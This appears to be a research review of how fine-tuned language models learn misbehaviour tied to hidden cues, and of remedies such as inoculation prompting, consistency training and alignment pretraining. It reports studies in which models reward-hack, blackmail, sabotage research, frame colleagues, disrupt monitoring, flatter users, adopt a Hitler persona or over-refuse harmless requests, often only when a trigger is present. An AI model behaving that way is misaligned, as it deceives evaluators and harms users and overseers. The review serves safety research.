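Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported repairing a model by training it on secure code. This may also have left some misbehaviour that appears only with cues from the original training, and that the usual test questions missed. However, secure code pairs the coding cue with good behaviour, so training on it may weaken the link between the cue and misbehaviour more than training on chat does.

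### The teaching control

As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which users ask for insecure code for teaching, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and tested it with prompts that mentioned class materials and a legitimate purpose. It gave misaligned answers to these prompts 7.1% of the time on average, compared with nearly zero without this framing. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the framing.

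With the same framing, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, so the original finding largely holds for the original model. Asking for the flawed code also made a large difference in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to standard questions about 50% of the time after training on unrequested insecure code. A harmless reason for bad behaviour therefore seems to limit how far the behaviour spreads, but the reason can become a cue for misbehaviour.

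### Formatting tags with no good examples

In the mixing experiments, the good examples could have taught the models when not to misbehave. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether misbehaviour can come to depend on a cue without such examples. He fine-tuned three open models on bad medical advice only. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag, and each reply did so. He then asked the models the standard questions with and without this instruction.

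| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Training on the same kind of data without tags made 9.5% to 23.5% of answers misaligned. The tags therefore confined the misbehaviour without reducing it much. Adding untagged good medical advice to the training data made little difference. Saxena calls this semantic containment and concludes that a cue can confine misbehaviour by itself.

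That conclusion is slightly too strong, because all three models were already finished assistants. Their earlier post-training contained many good answers without these tags, which could have supplied the contrast. Ruling this out would require repeating the experiment on base models.

Saxena also argues that the models respond to the instruction's meaning rather than its exact wording. When he reworded the instruction, Qwen's rate fell from 21.8% to between 10.0% and 11.2%, still far above its rate without any instruction. In another version, the training instruction told the model to start its reply with a phrase about something looking like a duck, and variants about quacking or walking like a duck worked about as well. But every reworded instruction named the tags and every variant mentioned a duck, so shared words could explain much of this. An instruction with the same meaning but none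 of the same words would be a better test.

The tags contained the misbehaviour less well for bad financial advice. Without them, the three models still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for dangerous sports advice. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are spread throughout a model's general knowledge, which makes them harder to isolate. The standard questions may also be more similar to the financial data, since one asks how to make money quickly.

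### How inoculation prompting works

Developers use inoculation prompting to try to create this kind of containment deliberately. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave that instruction out when the model is in use. For example, if the training data is full of flattering replies, they might add an instruction to flatter the user.

The method works by reducing how much the model has to change. Suppose a model gives a flattering reply a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. The loss is −log p, so it starts at 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. With the instruction present, becoming more flattering in general can reduce the loss only a little. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that only instructions with a relevant meaning worked, which fits this account. The persona explanation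 predicts something similar, as it did for swearing at a user's request.

The same process could also teach the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction. Tan and colleagues noted that their models might have learned to show the unwanted behaviour only when a cue is present.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious. Without a system prompt, the trained model seemed well behaved. It misbehaved when they restored the training prompt, but this is weak evidence of a hidden problem because that prompt explicitly described the model as malicious. More worryingly, it also misbehaved with harmless system prompts, including one that described it as seeking the truth. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a copy trained on secure code did so.

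Their next test used the questions and answers based on Hitler's biography. In this version of the data, those 90 examples share an unusual format and are mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on this mix adopts the Hitler persona when a question has that format. The inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. It failed in one of ten training runs, and the team excluded that run. The table shows how often the other models identified themselves as Hitler and gave misaligned answers when questions had the unusual format.

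| Training and test condition | Identified as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation, no system prompt | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | almost never | 6% |
| Inoculated, instruction restored | nearly 100% | 13% |

Instructions similar to the original could also bring the persona back, including one to be funny when roleplaying and one that forbade unexpected characters. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and with the instruction to be funny, some models never identified as Hitler while others did in up to 90% of answers. When the team inoculated with a different instruction, to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century might, only system prompts very close to it brought the persona back. The choice of inoculation instruction therefore affects how broad a range of prompts can trigger the persona.

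### Real reduction or concealment?

These results fit two explanations of inoculation prompting, which can both be true of the same model. The hopeful one is that the instruction removes most of the pressure to learn the bad behaviour, so the model learns less of it. The other is that the model learns just as much but shows it only in certain contexts.

Riché and nielsrolf call the second process conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). A behaviour is conditionalized to a pattern if the model shows it much more often on prompts with that pattern than on a varied set of prompts without it. Any fixed text might cause conditionalization. Genuine inoculation should suppress only the behaviour the instruction describes, whereas conditionalization can suppress everything the model learned in training, including what the developer wanted.

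The researchers therefore trained models with irrelevant text in the prompt, such as a fact about Venus. This suppressed some of the trained behaviours too, in several of their seven experimental set-ups. For insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Even switching from one neutral system prompt in training to another in testing lowered the measured rate of misalignment. In an experiment with Spanish text in capital letters, however, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more widely.

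Riché and nielsrolf also replaced the single inoculating instruction with thousands of rewordings, so that the model couldn't rely on fixed text. When the wanted behaviour was answering in French and the unwanted one was being playful, this restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other set-ups, the unwanted behaviour came back as well. They conclude that inoculation is mainly genuine when it works well, but that conditionalization accounts for part of its measured success, though they couldn't determine how much. Their models were small, and each condition had only one training run.

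Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used the activations of inoculated models to predict which prompts bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, with an instruction to be malicious. They then tried many system prompts and, much as Li and colleagues had done with test questions, measured how similar the activations just before the reply were to the average for the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the 7-billion-weight model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-weight one. For text similarity between the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was larger for a harmless trained habit, writing in capital letters, where the correlation was at least 0.90 for activation similarity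 and slightly negative for text similarity.

This could explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes works as a cue, since a model may represent a command and its negation in similar ways. It also fits Li and colleagues' results. But Kwon and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the behaviour changed, so the evidence is only correlational. They also chose the layer where internal similarity predicted best, an advantage the text measure didn't have.

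### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

Most of these experiments train a model on answers it didn't write. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which are already probable given the instruction, so it should have less left to learn and therefore less to conceal.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself and another on wrong answers from Qwen3 32B. The training prompts for both included an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. When they tested the copies with the same instruction, the first gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions and the second to 21.6%. The first gave no misaligned answers when tested with instructions that resembled or reversed the original. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3 32B.

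Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, perhaps because Qwen3 wrote in its reasoning that the user wants a wrong answer. With the instruction restored, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3 wrote without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on both the reasoning and the answers that Qwen3 wrote when it reasoned first. When the team removed the reasoning but kept the same answers, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't come from training on the reasoning itself. It may have come from differences in the answers, or from the empty reasoning tags left in the data.

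These findings help to explain a more encouraging result from Anthropic. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's own training. The models learned from their own answers and reasoned throughout. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), which is less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. But the tests left out the training instruction, so they don't show how the models would behave with it or with similar text. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

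### Safety training that works only in chat

The same study by MacDiarmid and colleagues provides evidence that a subject area or kind of task can be a cue. After models learned reward hacking and became broadly misaligned, the researchers gave them ordinary safety training based on human feedback, with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

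The 70% figure compares results on agentic tests before and after the safety training, which makes it good evidence that good behaviour learned in chat didn't fully carry over. A gap between chat and agentic results would be weaker evidence, because those tests measure different things. The good behaviour seems to have become tied to the form of its training examples. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists safety training on diverse examples as one of three remedies that worked in the study, along with inoculation prompting and preventing the reward hacking.

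The size of the original effect may depend on the model and the training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat on coding problems but showed misalignment only in some tests. The table shows four training runs in which models were first trained on documents describing the cheats.

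| Model and run | Standard chat questions | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 2.5% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 3.5% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 2.1% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Testing with only the standard questions would have missed most of this misbehaviour. These models had no chat-based safety training after they learned to cheat, so a large difference between tests can occur without such training. The tests also don't show that a coding-like context causes the higher rates, because they differ in the temptations they present as well as in format. The smaller model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where cheating was impossible.

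### How clean data can strengthen a cue

Adding clean examples to the training data may strengthen misbehaviour that appears only with a cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on examples of reward hacking with an inoculating instruction. When they restored the instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the training data also included clean examples with an ordinary system prompt, the rate with the instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate without it did not change.

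Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model associates bad behaviour with a cue when clean examples of the same task, without the cue, rule out the task as the explanation. If the training data has only bad examples, all with the same kind of task and the same cue, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with the behaviour, and the model may mostly associate it with the task. A developer who tested the bad examples without the clean ones might therefore conclude that they were harmless.

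This seems to conflict with Saxena's finding that clean data made little difference. But the bad medical advice in his training data was already enough to produce high rates of misbehaviour with the cue, whereas the reward-hacking examples had almost no effect by themselves. Contrast with clean data may matter most when the bad examples are weak.

Clean examples can also be useful if the developer chooses their prompts carefully. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that when every training example carries the same inoculating instruction, none shows how the model should behave without it. They used six training sets in which most examples combined a wanted habit, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as writing in capitals. They gave the 5% of examples that were clean a variety of other system prompts, including some that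 forbade the unwanted behaviour, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training.

Compared with ordinary inoculation, this method led to less unwanted behaviour when prompts didn't ask for it, and it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three datasets that contained harmful advice. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones removed much of the benefit, but mistaking clean examples for bad ones did little harm, so it is safer to inoculate an example when in doubt.

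The original instruction could still bring out the unwanted behaviour. To make this less likely, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the bad replies that followed the instruction with good ones. The more they replaced, up to half, the less often the instruction brought the behaviour back. Together with Clarke and colleagues' results, this suggests that good examples weaken a cue's effect when they contain the cue, but can strengthen it when they don't.

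### What a clean test score covers

A low misalignment rate on standard questions is evidence about how a model behaves on similar prompts, but it is little evidence about prompts that resemble the training data. Testing more ordinary prompts may not help much. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a cue that makes a model misbehave 25% of the time, and the model otherwise behaves perfectly. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would find no misbehaviour about 78% of the time, but a service that answers ten million prompts a day would still produce about 2,500 bad answers daily.

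Dubiński and colleagues doubt that testers could guess the right cues without knowing the training data, and there are too many possible cues to try them all. They suggest broadening standard tests and using automated searches such as SURF, which Murray and colleagues built to find unexpected failures. Measuring internal similarity, as Kwon and colleagues did, could help testers choose which prompts to try. However, testers would need access to the model's activations and would have to suspect particular training examples of being bad.

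Unlike outside testers, a developer can see its training data, so it can ask the same safety questions using the layout, subject area and system prompt of each part of that data, and compare the answers with those to the plain versions. This would have found the link between insecure code and Python formatting, which the standard questions missed, but it won't find a cue that nobody has noticed in the data.

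## Training methods that aim to separate values from style

A developer who knows about a misleading cue can balance the training data for it, as Klerings and colleagues did by varying grammar and Xiao and colleagues did with SafeStyle. Other methods, such as Zhao and colleagues' penalty on changes to the default persona, don't require a list of misleading cues. Researchers have also trained models to answer different versions of a prompt the same way, to learn the reasons behind good behaviour, and, before post-training begins, to predict that AI systems will behave well.

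### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when someone alters a prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this procedure:

1. They took a plain prompt and added irrelevant text to it, such as a user's opinion or a role for the model to play.
2. The model answered the plain prompt.
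3. They fine-tuned the model to give that same answer, y, to the altered prompt.

```
loss = −log p( y | altered prompt ),   with y drawn from p₀( · | plain prompt )
```

Nobody has to write the answers or identify which feature of the altered prompt caused the problem. Of the harmful requests, the team used only those that the model refused in plain form but answered when altered.

In Gemini 2.5 Flash, this training cut the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made over-refusal substantially more common, and the trained model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. With a variant that matches the model's activations instead of its answers, the model answered 88.3% of these requests, but attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average over two test sets, compared with 5.7% for matching answers. Irpan and colleagues expect that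 adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce over-refusal.

The tests mixed kinds of alteration used in training with new kinds, so the 2.9% figure is weak evidence of how well the model handles the new ones. If a tenth of the test requests used new kinds, up to 29% of those requests could have succeeded. People also still have to choose the alterations for training, so the method depends on their guesses about where to look, even though they don't have to diagnose the problem first.

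Results in other models are weaker. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained five open models to give matching answers when prompts were altered. The average attack success rate on harmful requests from the same collection went from 35% to 36%. Training the models to match their attention weights instead lowered the average to 27%, but raised the rate in one model, Qwen3 4B, from 6% to 27%. The team used different alterations from those used with Gemini and only 65 to 175 requests per model, which may explain why matching answers helped so much less than it had in Gemini.

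### Repairing leaks from inoculation prompting

Consistency training has worked better on misbehaviour that has a known source and that an inoculating instruction can bring back. Gautam and colleagues produced this misbehaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them on reckless advice about extreme sports, with an instruction that described the bad behaviour. The fine-tuned models gave almost no misaligned answers without the instruction, but when it was present, 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned.

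To repair the models, the team collected 200 answers that each model gave without the instruction. They then trained each model, in a single pass through the data, to give the same answers with the instruction in the prompt. Misalignment when the instruction was present fell to nearly zero in all three models. As a control, training on 200 ordinary instructions only partly closed the gap, so the repair needed more than extra training.

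The team also tried 17 other system prompts, including rewordings of the instruction and indirect prompts, such as one about a sports professional chatting with a friend. After the repair, no reworded or indirect prompt produced more than 3% misaligned answers in the sports models. In models trained on bad medical or financial advice, only a prompt that openly described the model as malicious still produced more than 4%.

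This tests the repair on unseen wording, and the repair takes little work. Gautam and Shah describe it on LessWrong as copying good behaviour from one context into another. But the team knew which instruction had caused the leak, and the rewordings and indirect prompts stay close to it. A cue in a different form, such as the Python template that Dubiński and colleagues used, would be a harder test. A model that learns to disregard one instruction could also start to disregard useful ones. Irpan and colleagues raise a similar concern, that models may learn to ignore too much of a prompt.

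### When consistency makes a model worse

If a model behaves badly on plain prompts, consistency training will copy that behaviour to the altered versions. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on models they had deliberately given various faults. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used. Each figure comes from 20 training runs.

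| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading feature | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The third row is the closest to entanglement. The models had learned from restaurant reviews in which certain features, such as a mention of "ambiance", were associated with certain ratings, and the test reversed that link. Neither change in that row was statistically significant. With the other five methods, the fault became less common in half of the runs, as we would expect by chance. Rating restaurants doesn't involve values, but if consistency training reliably stopped models from relying on incidental cues, it should have helped here.

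Sycophancy increased because these models already flattered users on plain prompts, and training on their own answers reinforced the flattery. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models and left it almost unchanged in assistants that had already received ordinary post-training. Correcting a model's behaviour on plain prompts before consistency training is therefore safer. Even then, developers should check for side effects. On a standard test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

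Training against one kind of pressure can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. They then gave it biographical facts about notorious people, including Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt the person's character. Training raised the model's average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. The team suggests that the model had learned to be cooperative and treated facts placed after the question as an instruction to play the role.

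### Training on reasons and principles

A training example that includes the reason for a response is harder to fit with a shortcut based on style. For instance, a refusal to write a threatening letter to a neighbour fits the rule "refuse curt commands" less well if it explains the harm the letter would do.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared training a model on right actions with training it on the reasons for them. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%.

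A 3-million-token set of chats in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas worked as well as the set of temptation scenarios, which had about 85 million tokens. Most of the work in this approach is preparing good data. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. Rewriting probably improved the advice as well as the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons alone contributed.

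The advice chats differ from the tests in both format and task, since in the tests the model acts for itself and uses software tools. This is a bigger change than a new tone or sentence pattern. However, the tests didn't use matched pairs, so they can't show whether style still affects the trained model's choices. Before this training, an incidental cue did affect the model's behavior. In a version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

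Kutasov and colleagues also made the training environments more varied by adding descriptions of software tools and a wider range of system prompts to ordinary chats about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the agentic tests improved faster than with the plain chats. Developers can use this method without knowing which feature of a chat the model has come to depend on, although they still have to decide what to vary.

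Anthropic says it explains its values in the January 2026 constitution, instead of listing standalone principles as before, so that models can apply broad principles in new situations. Askell and colleagues also try to give reasons for the strict rules that the document keeps. Anthropic's choice doesn't prove that the method works, but experiments provide better evidence. In one by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

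Li and colleagues teach principles at a similar point in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Before fine-tuning, they train a model on documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave. The model then generalises differently from the same fine-tuning examples depending on the specification's content. This addresses the ambiguity that allows entanglement, because the documents can lead the model to favour one of several rules that fit the examples. A badly written specification could therefore lead it to favour the wrong one.

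*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model to behave as its own stated principles require. The method can also change the model's explanations to match its behaviour. That would make the explanations more accurate, but it would not stop refusals from depending on tone.

### Alignment during pretraining

Developers can also try to influence a model's values before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the descriptions of AI in the training text. For one model, about 1% of the text was machine-written documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted well. These documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, so good behaviour didn't always appear in the same style.

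The team tested the models with 4,174 scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. They had written the documents to match some of the scenarios and kept the others separate. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched by documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
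| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence because none of the added documents covered those scenarios. Some of the benefit survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, it scored about 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, so trying the method takes much less compute.

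These results show that the effect extends to new scenarios, but they don't show whether it extends to new styles. Every question was in English and offered two choices. The team averaged the results over eight prompt layouts, which reduces the influence of any one layout but doesn't test changes of tone, dialect or language. The method also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on harmful data.

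Inoculation prompting can fill that gap. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied it to two models with alignment pretraining and one ordinary model. With a strong inoculating instruction, emergent misalignment fell from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. Alignment pretraining didn't interfere with inoculation, but it didn't visibly add to the protection either. Some protection remained when the researchers restored the instruction for testing, which suggests that inoculation had done more than make the misaligned behaviour depend on the instruction.

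Inoculating a model earlier in training doesn't necessarily stop misaligned behaviour from leaking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, using instructions built around an invented token. A system prompt that evoked quarantine raised the misalignment rate from 21% to 51% on one set of questions and from 17% to 37% on a less familiar set. Negating the original instruction often brought the behaviour back too.

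### Testing on unseen styles

All these methods are limited because nobody knows the full set of misleading cues. Researchers can measure only the cues they think of, and they are likely to think of the same ones when they design the training and the test. A fair test should therefore hold out whole families of cues from training. If the training varies tense, politeness and layout, the test might vary dialect, language and subject area. Results on reworded training prompts are much weaker evidence that a method has separated values from style.

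Researchers should also report results for familiar and unseen cues separately. Suppose a method cuts the effect of style, Δ, from 30 percentage points to 2 for nine familiar cues but leaves it at 30 for one unseen cue. The average over all ten is 4.8 points, which looks like success even though the method didn't reduce the effect of the unseen cue.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one version, these rewards applied only to conversations about health, which made up 5% of the training. This version did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health than a comparison model given the same amount of standard training. A version trained on many subjects did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse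 on three. The same design could test whether good behaviour carries over to a different dialect or tone, for instance by rewarding it only in formal conversations and testing it in slang.

Kwon and colleagues found that a model's activations predict which cues will revive a behaviour better than the cues' wording does. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) found something similar for values. Across 66 values, methods based on activations were better than methods based on written descriptions at predicting how training on one value would affect the others. Testers could use such measures to choose some held-out cues that the model represents as close to its training data and others that it represents as distant.

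The held-out cues should include some that sound harmless or helpful. Dubiński and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misaligned answers in one of their inoculated models. They also found prompts that didn't bring back the Hitler persona but still made misaligned answers more common, so a test should measure more than the behaviour the training targeted.

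For each held-out style, the test also needs matched harmless requests, human checks of the rewriting, and small changes in content that should alter the answer. Otherwise, a model that ignores half of every prompt could pass. A control model should receive the same amount of ordinary training, because Africa and Mani found that just training models on their own answers reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, though only slightly on average.

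The held-out styles must also stay out of later training. If a developer trains the model on examples meant to fix a failure the test revealed, a better score on that test may show only that the model has learned those examples. Kutasov and colleagues describe such a case. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.
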